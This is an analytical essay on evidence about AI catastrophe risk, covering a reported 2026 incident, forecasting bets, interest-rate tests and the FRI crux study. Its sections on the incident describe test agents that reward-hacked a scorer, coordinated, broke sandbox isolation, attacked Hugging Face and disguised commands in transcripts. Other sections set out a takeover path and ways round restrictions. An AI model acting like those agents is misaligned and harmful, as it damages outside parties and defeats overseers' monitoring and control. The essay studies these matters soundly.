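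The possibility that later systems may differ weakens the evidence from good behaviour as well as bad. Someone who dismisses years of friendly chatbots for that reason can't then give the blackmail full weight. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that developers work hard to make models seem normal and pleasant, so strange behaviour that appears despite this pressure is more revealing than pleasant behaviour that results from it. The argument is reasonable for the antisemitic posts and the delusions, but weaker for cheating, which training can reward by accident.

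Each generation of models is more capable than the last, so researchers can observe whether behaviour carries over across smaller gaps in capability. So far, cheating has. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests in early 2025, METR found cheating on much longer tasks a year later, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that reward hacks have become more complex as models have improved. OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and patching these hacks, so their persistence is evidence against the view that iteration will remove the fault. But the trend does not yet include systems that could take over.

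### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents acting outside their permitted scope began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses for the public. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did over about a week. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

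Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They had read that the automatic scorer would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, so they divided up the work of fooling it. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

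The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. The version of the report posted on LessWrong describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, but few others declined. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. The behaviour was much rarer among all the agents OpenAI launched. There were tens of thousands of them, and if that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 percent attacked Hugging Face.

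In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The 198 of 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that running the models with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

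But training had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training of the main model involved and found that it had increasingly tried to probe its environment and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The first agent left a message for others on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*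 describes Anthropic models that also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. Nor did they examine the most important of the open questions for predictions about catastrophe, which is whether the agents in the incident would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

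### Which predictions the intrusion bears out

Writers worried about AI risk have long predicted that an AI pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and get round restrictions. The behaviour of the July agents clearly supports this prediction. They collected passwords and access that might help with many tasks, and some stopped working on their own assignments to do so. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes a description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

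Barnett and colleagues also deserve some credit, because they wrote that the most plausible future risks had precedents in existing systems, and they named reward hacking. The intrusion grew out of reward hacking, but their description of rare, human-like faults gave little reason to expect its scale. The likelihood ratio probably favours the sceptics' opponents, but far less than it would if the sceptics had denied that models cheat.

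The incident also bears on the dispute between Barak, who expects a series of growing failures before any catastrophe, and those who expect AI to behave well until it can win. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and people caught them. This is close to the kind of event Kokotajlo had said he did not expect before a takeover, although the agents wanted a better score and were not scheming to gain power over their developer, and Kokotajlo spoke of several such incidents. Still, it favours Barak's account of how the danger would develop, and developers can learn from it.

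The reports leave other predictions untested. They do not show that the agents had lethal goals, or that they would have kept going once they had the score they wanted. The evidence on deception is mixed. About 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised in the record, although the ones investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Agents this conspicuous were not patiently hiding their intentions, but that is little evidence about whether a more capable model would.

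### How each camp reads it

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately and tried to steal the answers. She had not expected over a thousand to cooperate, or some to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. Compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover.

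That figure is a distance, not a probability, and it depends on the path she has in mind. She imagines agents that run a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, and gradually gain control as the company hands over more of its work. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Even with a date, the forecast would be hard to score because a successful operation would stay hidden. Researchers could instead test the ability in a controlled exercise.

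80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that arguments that were once theoretical are now "being borne out by reality", though it accepts that the incidents caused no significant damage. This is true of the arguments about reward hacking and getting round restrictions, but not yet of the argument that such behaviour leads to permanent loss of control.

Early sceptics questioned the facts. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* pointed out that all the information came from interested parties, that someone might have configured the test badly, and that the story made OpenAI's technology look impressive. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary that asked whether the incident was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answered such doubts partly by citing the consequences, including an alliance of more than 40 companies and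 organisations to develop defences.

The August reports make a stunt much less plausible. OpenAI admitted embarrassing failures, and outside researchers had access to over a thousand transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents. The suspicion of human error was partly correct, since OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks and a route around their isolation, and had missed the warnings. But these mistakes don't explain why hundreds of agents used that route to attack an outsider.

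One commenter on Cotra's post doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description and suggests that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. The two camps could test this explanation by giving agents a legitimate way to report that a task is impossible. The explanation would gain support if nearly all the misconduct then stopped, and lose some if agents kept gathering access anyway.

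### Could a model test the extinction claim?

If present systems can't settle the question and stronger ones are too dangerous to experiment on, theory might settle it instead. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines whether it could, without taking a position on whether the danger is real. The paper considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. It calls this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

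The argument for the hypothesis rests on four claims. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an AI with a flawed goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because almost anything there can serve as a resource. Third, humans depend on that environment to survive. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI can evade restrictions, for instance by working through people, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or doing something its designers did not foresee.

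Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need in order to test this argument. They compare it to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. The model can be inaccurate in many ways, but a model with a stationary Moon is useless. They arrive at five conditions for AI:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must not be basic building blocks. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty.
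- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash is not enough.
- The AI must have at least one of the listed ways round its restrictions.
- The designers must have tried to represent reality, and not just built a convenient puzzle.

To prove anything, experts must also be able to find the AI's near-optimal strategies and show rigorously that they are near-optimal. They can do this for simple decision problems and some forms of poker, but these fail the other conditions. The real world meets the five conditions but is far too complicated to solve. Each condition makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that meets all five may be too hard to analyse rigorously. Gathering evidence by experiment instead may require building ever more powerful AI, which would increase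 the risk being studied. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that present scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of AI-caused extinction, whether or not it is real.

This is a reason for caution, but they say only that a manageable model might be impossible, and they have not proved it. The hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, so even a proof would leave open whether any real AI could optimise that hard. And a model too complex to solve can still be useful for experiments.

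### Testing the links separately

Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar proposal for experiments. Researchers would measure how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, how often they stop it once they detect it, and how often essential services recover when people don't stop it. These measurements would take the place of a direct estimate of the probability of extinction.

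The probability of stopping an incident is then

P(stopped) = P(detected in time) × P(stopped, given detection in time)

If monitoring catches 80 percent of attempted break-outs in time, and staff stop 90 percent of those, then staff stop 72 percent of all attempts (0.8 × 0.9) and fail to stop 28 percent. Monitoring that catches 95 percent would reduce the failures to 14.5 percent if staff remained as effective. Both camps can accept that these quantities matter, and researchers can measure them without waiting for a disaster.

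In July, OpenAI detected the attack on Hugging Face too late to stop it, since it had ended by 13 July, but early enough to begin stopping the remaining test runs. One incident is not enough to estimate how often detection comes in time. OpenAI later ran an automatic reviewer over records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for. A stronger test would use kinds of misconduct that the reviewer's designers had not seen, and would count false alarms as well as misses.

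Sienicki and Sienicki warn that such rates apply to the systems and conditions in which researchers measured them. A monitor that catches 95 percent of break-outs by agents that write down their plans openly might catch far fewer by agents that try to mislead human reviewers. The two camps could agree on the measured rate and still expect very different results from the next generation of systems.

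## Finding bets that both sides will take

Two people who expect different things from the next generation of AI can bet on it. Each has to assign a probability to the same event, and the loser can't easily claim afterwards to have expected the result. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several hours in written conversation looking for such bets and agreed on one.

### An offer to bet on anything

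Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky had been saying that events such as the success of the Go program AlphaGo kept surprising people who believed in gradual progress. Christiano denied that such events had surprised him. He replied that if Yudkowsky's view had really predicted the past better, it should also predict something about the next few years better, and he expected to win most of the bets.

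Christiano's best-known forecast, that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles within one year, made a poor bet. Yudkowsky was confident that it was wrong, but he expected growth to stay close to normal until an AI killed everyone, so he couldn't win before then. Christiano later suggested a version that Yudkowsky could win sooner. Christiano gave more than a 25 percent chance that automation would cause growth above 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once it was clear that no time remained for four such years, for example if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before.

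The new target is easier to reach than the old one. Four years of 10 percent growth raise output by 46 percent, while doubling it in four years takes about 19 percent growth a year. Christiano still found the bet unsatisfying, because it would pay Yudkowsky only shortly before the end and on rather arbitrary conditions.

They also looked for a bet on Codex, an early coding assistant from OpenAI. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two, so he considered betting that revenue would not follow Christiano's smooth curve. Christiano wanted a single figure, with one of them betting above it and the other below, because he doubted that a commercial flop would surprise him more than it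 would surprise Yudkowsky. Revenue might also be a misleading measure, because competition among companies selling similar assistants can hold their income far below what the product is worth to its users.

Another possible bet concerned the chip maker Nvidia. Christiano predicted that competition would erode its large profit margin and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, but he thought observers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. They set no time period for the forecast. Nvidia later became the world's most valuable company. A public forecast can count for or against the person who made it even if nobody bets against it.

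### Two explanations for the shortage

In Yudkowsky's account, his own theory predicts business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while Christiano's predicts smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He thought bets were scarce because both of them would extend the same trend lines in the meantime. Yudkowsky thinks transformative AI will depend on a discovery, as the first aeroplane did. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his argument, the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that had failed. On this view, years of steady revenue and benchmark scores are little help in predicting when the discovery will come.

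To get round this, Cotra, who joined the conversation, suggested choosing a large set of performance measures and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would both set their odds by looking up how often trends had broken in the past, arrive at similar numbers and have nothing to bet on. He also expected trends on benchmarks to hold more reliably than other trends, because developers work to improve those particular scores. He thought people's general impression of a model's intelligence was harder to manipulate, but also much harder to write into a bet.

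Christiano said he had offered to forecast many quantities, including profits, jobs and benchmark scores, and had received few numbers in return. He accepted that his central disagreement with Yudkowsky might have no early consequences, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim that recent history supported his view.

Christiano's complaint is fair. Someone who says that AlphaGo refuted gradualism is claiming that the rival views implied different probabilities for it, and those views should then imply different probabilities for some future events too. But Yudkowsky may still have no early test for the claim he cares about most, because two theories can imply the same predictions about every trend up to a threshold and different ones about what happens beyond it.

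Bets on unlikely events suit this kind of dispute, because one side thinks surprises are common and the other thinks they are rare. In Christiano's example, Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising developments a 20 percent chance, and Christiano gives each 5 percent. If the developments are independent and none happens, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, in favour of Christiano's view. If exactly one happens, that development contributes a factor of 20/5, or 4, in favour of Yudkowsky's view, and the four that don't happen reduce the ratio to about 2. Either result would be informative, but the two would have to find five such developments.

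### The Olympiad bet

The development they did find was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Contestants work on six hard problems over two days, and about 8 percent of them win gold. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs could improve much faster than Christiano expected. Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4 percent chance of gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, twice the figure on the forecasting site Metaculus. Christiano then saw from past contests that solving four problems is sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate to 8 percent.

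In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky, in which they staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest earned gold under its time limits. Silver or bronze would not count. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability of gold as exactly 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

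These terms left a lot open. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano clarified them in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, and they could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. They could, however, divide the computing power of one attempt among a hundred approaches.

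One ambiguity remained, about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before the contest that July. Christiano wrote that he would have given about a 10 percent chance to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. If the first success had come in November, each could reasonably have claimed to be right about the event he had predicted.

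In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days, far over Christiano's limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later, a version of the company's Gemini model solved five, working from the official problems and writing its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), this was exactly the threshold for gold, and an experimental OpenAI model got the same score from three former medallists OpenAI had asked to grade it. Neither model solved the sixth problem.

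The organisers confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but they did not check the system that produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students. He pointed out that a team of students would do much better if its leader could offer hints, let them confer, or submit only their best attempts. Google had given its model general tips on Olympiad problems and a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. Christiano's rules did not forbid this, and a reader of his original post reported that the Manifold market had resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

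### What the medal was worth as evidence

The gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's odds (16 percent) as on his opponent's (8 percent), which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who had trusted the two men's views equally would now put 67 percent on Yudkowsky's. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84/92, or 0.91, and the same person would have put 48 percent on his view.

Suppose this person thinks the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent if Yudkowsky's general view is right and 20 percent if Christiano's is. Their overall estimate then rises from 55 to 67 percent. That is a large change to base on a mathematics contest, and Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably update much less. Neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours, so the bet tested their quick guesses more than their theories. One reader of Christiano's post preferred a ratio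 of about 1.05, which would raise the estimate by less than one percentage point.

The odds also depended on how much each man had looked into the contest. If they had fixed the bet a few days earlier, when Christiano was still at 4 percent, the same medal would have given a ratio of 4 and moved the undecided person to 80 percent. Christiano had doubled his figure after reading about medal thresholds, not after any news about AI. He later added that Yudkowsky had picked the question they disagreed on most. Anyone who searches many topics for the largest disagreement is likely to find one where the other person has made an unusual mistake, so a win on that topic overstates how often the searcher is right.

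Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal for an AI might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. The first change moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he was treating the medal as about 2.3 times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming than if it is not. Since he gave gold an 8 percent chance, his probability of a fast takeoff should have fallen to about 28.3 percent if no AI had won (0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 28.3 = 30).

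He also explained why the result would have little bearing on the deeper disagreement. Few companies had invested in proving theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. A sudden success there would not contradict his belief that progress is smooth in fields where many people compete and spend heavily.

The bet did not cover how the models would win, though that is informative too. Christiano had thought that a specialised theorem prover might win gold in a year with convenient problems, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In 2025, language models won gold with proofs in ordinary prose, which was a surprise, but the problem they missed was the hard combinatorics one, as he had expected. After the result, one reader of the original post admitted losing track of which ideas the bet was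 supposed to test.

### A bundle of milestones

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the essay that calls the case for doom unfalsifiable, publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines. They would stake up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included high scores on several benchmarks, a billion-dollar training run, an Olympiad gold and a robot that could empty a dishwasher. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, about two years before the deadline.

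A bundle of milestones protects both sides against one badly worded milestone and can also be more informative than a single event. Suppose a bundle has seven milestones, and one person gives each a 30 percent chance while the other gives each 15 percent. If the milestones are independent, the chance that at least two occur is 67 percent for the first person and 28 percent for the second.

| Bet | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
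|---|---|---|
| One milestone | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| At least two of seven | 2.4 | 0.46 |

Bundling milestones into one bet helps mainly when the answer is no, because the failure of the whole bundle is much harder to explain away than the failure of one milestone. The gain is smaller than it would be if the milestones were independent, because better language models improve several benchmark scores at once.

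Losing the bet moved Barnett towards shorter timelines, but he did not join those concerned about AI risk. The bet's milestones measured AI's capabilities without testing what goals it would have.

### How to bet on the end of the world

People could address that disagreement by betting on the catastrophe itself. Anyone who correctly predicts human extinction will be unable to collect, but the sceptic can solve this by paying first. The concerned person can spend the stake now, and repays R times that amount after T years if humanity still exists.

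Suppose the stake is $1 and the yearly interest rate is i. If the concerned person invested the dollar, it would grow to (1+i)^T dollars by the end of the bet. They have to repay R dollars, but only if the world survives. If they think the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected repayment is (1 − p) × R. They break even when the two amounts are equal:

(1+i)^T = (1 − p) × R

p = 1 − (1+i)^T / R

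A concerned person whose probability is above the break-even probability and a sceptic whose probability is below it both expect to gain from the bet on average. If the break-even probability is 35 percent, someone at 60 percent and someone at 5 percent should both want to bet.

The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The multiple R is 2, the period T is about 13 years, and i must be the interest rate after inflation. If i is 2 percent, (1+i)^T is 1.02¹³, or 1.29, and the break-even probability is 1 − 1.29/2, or 35 percent.

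In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a sceptic who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a bigger and shorter bet with Greg Colbourn. Grilo staked €10,000 that AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2027. If the repayment is twice the stake in real terms, as in Caplan's bet, and the period is about three and a half years, the break-even probability of extinction at 2 percent interest is 46 percent. Over that shorter period, this is a risk of about 16 percent a year, whereas 35 percent over 13 years is about 3 percent a year.

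The table gives the break-even probability for other interest rates, and for a bet that repays four times the stake.

| Real interest rate | Double after 13 years | Double after 3.5 years | Four times after 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 68% |
| 5% | 6% | 41% | 53% |
| 7% | Below 0 | 37% | 40% |

A long bet that only doubles the stake is therefore weak evidence of what the concerned person believes. Caplan's terms amount to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Someone paying a higher rate on other debts could profit from those terms without expecting a catastrophe.

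Accepting a bet also shows only a lower limit on a person's probability. At 2 percent interest, someone who thought the world had a 95 percent chance of ending by 2030 should have been willing to repay up to 1.29/0.05, or about 26 times the stake. Refusing such terms would be weak evidence of insincerity, because they would owe $2,600 for every $100 received if they were wrong, and most people avoid even a small chance of ruin.

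### Default, delay and small stakes

The sceptic has to trust someone who may have planned as if the world would end. Suppose Caplan had thought there was a 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay even if the world survived. The expected repayment per dollar if the world survives falls from $2 to $1.60, so the bet is attractive only to a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe below 1 − 1.29/1.6, or 19 percent. If the chance of default is above 35 percent, even someone who considers catastrophe impossible should refuse. The usual remedy is to have a third party hold the money, but the concerned person wants to use the stake before the catastrophe, so locking up the full repayment would remove most of their reason to bet.

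The sceptic also gives up whatever else the money could have earned. If an investor expects shares to return 7 percent a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $241 over 13 years, so a promise of $200 would be a bad deal even if repayment were certain. People who bet on shorter questions have a milder version of this problem. Soon after the Olympiad market opened, a trader who thought its price was much too high bet against gold, but complained that this would tie up his money for years. Someone replying for Manifold suggested possible remedies, such as interest-free loans on small bets and a fee for holding idle cash. Although the trader was wrong about the medal, the price in a long-running market does partly reflect how willing people are to wait.

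Small stakes reduce the danger of default and the cost of delay, but they also weaken the evidence, because a person may bet $100 for fun, for publicity, or because they enjoy the argument. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another Olympiad bet, agreed on Twitter, with a named adjudicator to settle any disagreement about the result. The opponent, Michael Vassar, asked how winning such bets could be used to change other people's minds. A $500 payment can't do much to change them, and observers learn more from the odds and reasons the two sides wrote down.

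### Do interest rates already contain the answer?

An ordinary loan has the same structure as a prepaid bet. The lender pays first, and the borrower repays (1+i)^T times the loan if both are still there. If R equals (1+i)^T, the break-even probability is zero. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is at all likely should therefore be somewhat keener than other people to borrow and spend now.

In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish turned this idea into a test of what financial markets expect. If many investors thought AI would soon kill everyone, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make everyone rich, because people who will soon have plenty of money have less reason to save today. A standard approximation combines the two effects:

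r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how strongly people prefer having things sooner, g is the growth rate of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. The last term, h, is the yearly probability of extinction.

If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody expects extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If investors come to expect growth of 10 percent, the rate rises to 11 percent. If they instead expect a 20 percent chance of extinction over the next ten years, h is about 2.2 percent a year and the rate rises to 5.2 percent. In early 2023, the American government could borrow for thirty years at less than 2 percent above inflation. From rates this low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years.

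The test has clear advantages over a $100 bet because the stakes are enormous, nobody has to find a willing opponent, and careless investors lose money. But it measures only what investors believe, and they may not have thought hard about AI. The economists answer that anyone who knows better can profit by betting that long-term rates will rise. That person profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. On Yudkowsky's account, life looks normal until the world suddenly ends, so rates might never rise, and someone who was right about the risk would still lose money on the trade.

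Low interest rates may also be compatible with a belief in powerful AI. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, and so do people who expect that only owners of shares or land will have an income once machines do most of the work. Extra saving pushes rates down. The simple equation leaves out this effect because it assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth.

Moderate probabilities are also hard to detect, because their effect on interest rates is small. If investors see a 10 percent chance of 12 percent growth and otherwise expect 2 percent, their average expected growth is 3 percent. On the figures above, this raises the interest rate by only one percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move it as much.

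Even a large rise in real interest rates would be evidence mainly about AI timelines. A real rate of 5.2 percent could mean that investors see a one-in-five chance of extinction within a decade, or that they expect growth of 4.2 percent a year and no danger.

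## Searching for questions that would change minds by 2030

Losing a bet need not change what the loser thinks about catastrophe, as Barnett's loss shows. Another approach is to start from each person's estimate of the risk and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change that estimate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

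### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds. It followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that the forecasters had too little time to absorb the arguments, since they discussed a dozen other questions in the same few months.

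The institute therefore recruited fewer people and asked each to do more. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly and argued well, so their forecasts don't show what experts or forecasters in general believe.

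All of them estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted extinction as an existential catastrophe, as well as a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics read essays making the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. When each camp listed the other's best arguments at the end, the lists largely matched what the other camp had written about itself. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned participants'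 argument that survival requires many things to go right.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 short questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four longer ones that took about an hour. For every question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer turned out to be "yes".

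### Who moved, and why

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so the sceptics as a group did not clearly become more worried. After eight weeks, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher figure than the most worried sceptic.

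Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians had begun to take the subject seriously. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. A fourth had been reasoning from the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found that the record was less bleak than expected. A fifth now considered it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone, and the sixth gave no reason.

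Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic, whose estimate rose from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, had begun to worry about a period in which AI controls more and more but is not yet clearly superior to people. Another thought AI might prove so useful that people would deploy it where it could do great harm. One who lowered their estimate expected regulation to restrict open-source work and slow the technology down.

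The most instructive change came from a sceptic whose initial forecast was 0.000001 percent. The sceptic guessed they had an even chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it must therefore already be too low. They raised it a hundredfold, to 0.0001 percent.

Much of the change in the concerned group's views therefore came from the news rather than from the other camp's arguments. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part, so it could not measure how much the discussions added.

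### Measuring what an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would shift a person's estimate. A question about a shocking event can therefore score very low if almost nobody expects the event to happen.

Write U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes" to the crux question. Participants stated P(U), P(C) and the risk after a "yes". The organisers worked out the risk after a "no", because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the present one:

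P(U if no) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if yes)] / [1 − P(C)]

The next step is to measure the distance between an old forecast b and a new forecast a. The study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The logarithms are to base 10. This distance is based on the logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. KL(a, b) is the improvement that someone can expect in that score by switching from b to a, if a is the correct probability. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

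VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if yes), P(U)) + [1 − P(C)] × KL(P(U if no), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent and has a crux with a 20 percent chance of coming true. A "yes" would be good news and lower the risk to 6.2 percent. A "no" would raise it to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2)/0.8, or 29.7 percent. The two distances are KL(0.062, 0.25) = 0.0536 and KL(0.297, 0.25) = 0.0025, so

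VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

That number is easier to interpret when compared with the value of the most informative question possible, which is asking an all-knowing oracle whether AI will cause the catastrophe. For someone who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that it will, the oracle's answer has a value of 0.244, so this crux has about 5 percent of the maximum value.

Their sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent and also has a crux with a 20 percent chance of coming true. A "yes" would raise the risk to 3.37 percent and a "no" would lower it to 0.41 percent. The distances are 0.0076 and 0.0010, which gives

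VOI = 0.2 × 0.0076 + 0.8 × 0.0010 = 0.0023

The maximum for someone at 1 percent is 0.0243, because a person who is nearly certain has little left to learn. This crux therefore reaches about 9.5 percent of that maximum, a larger share than the concerned person's crux does, although this crux's absolute value is less than a fifth as large.

Both examples match typical results. Rosenberg and colleagues identified the best question for each participant, and the median value of these questions was 5.3 percent of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5 percent among the sceptics. The concerned person in the example would move by 7.5 percentage points on average, which is enough to matter for some decisions even though these shares are small.

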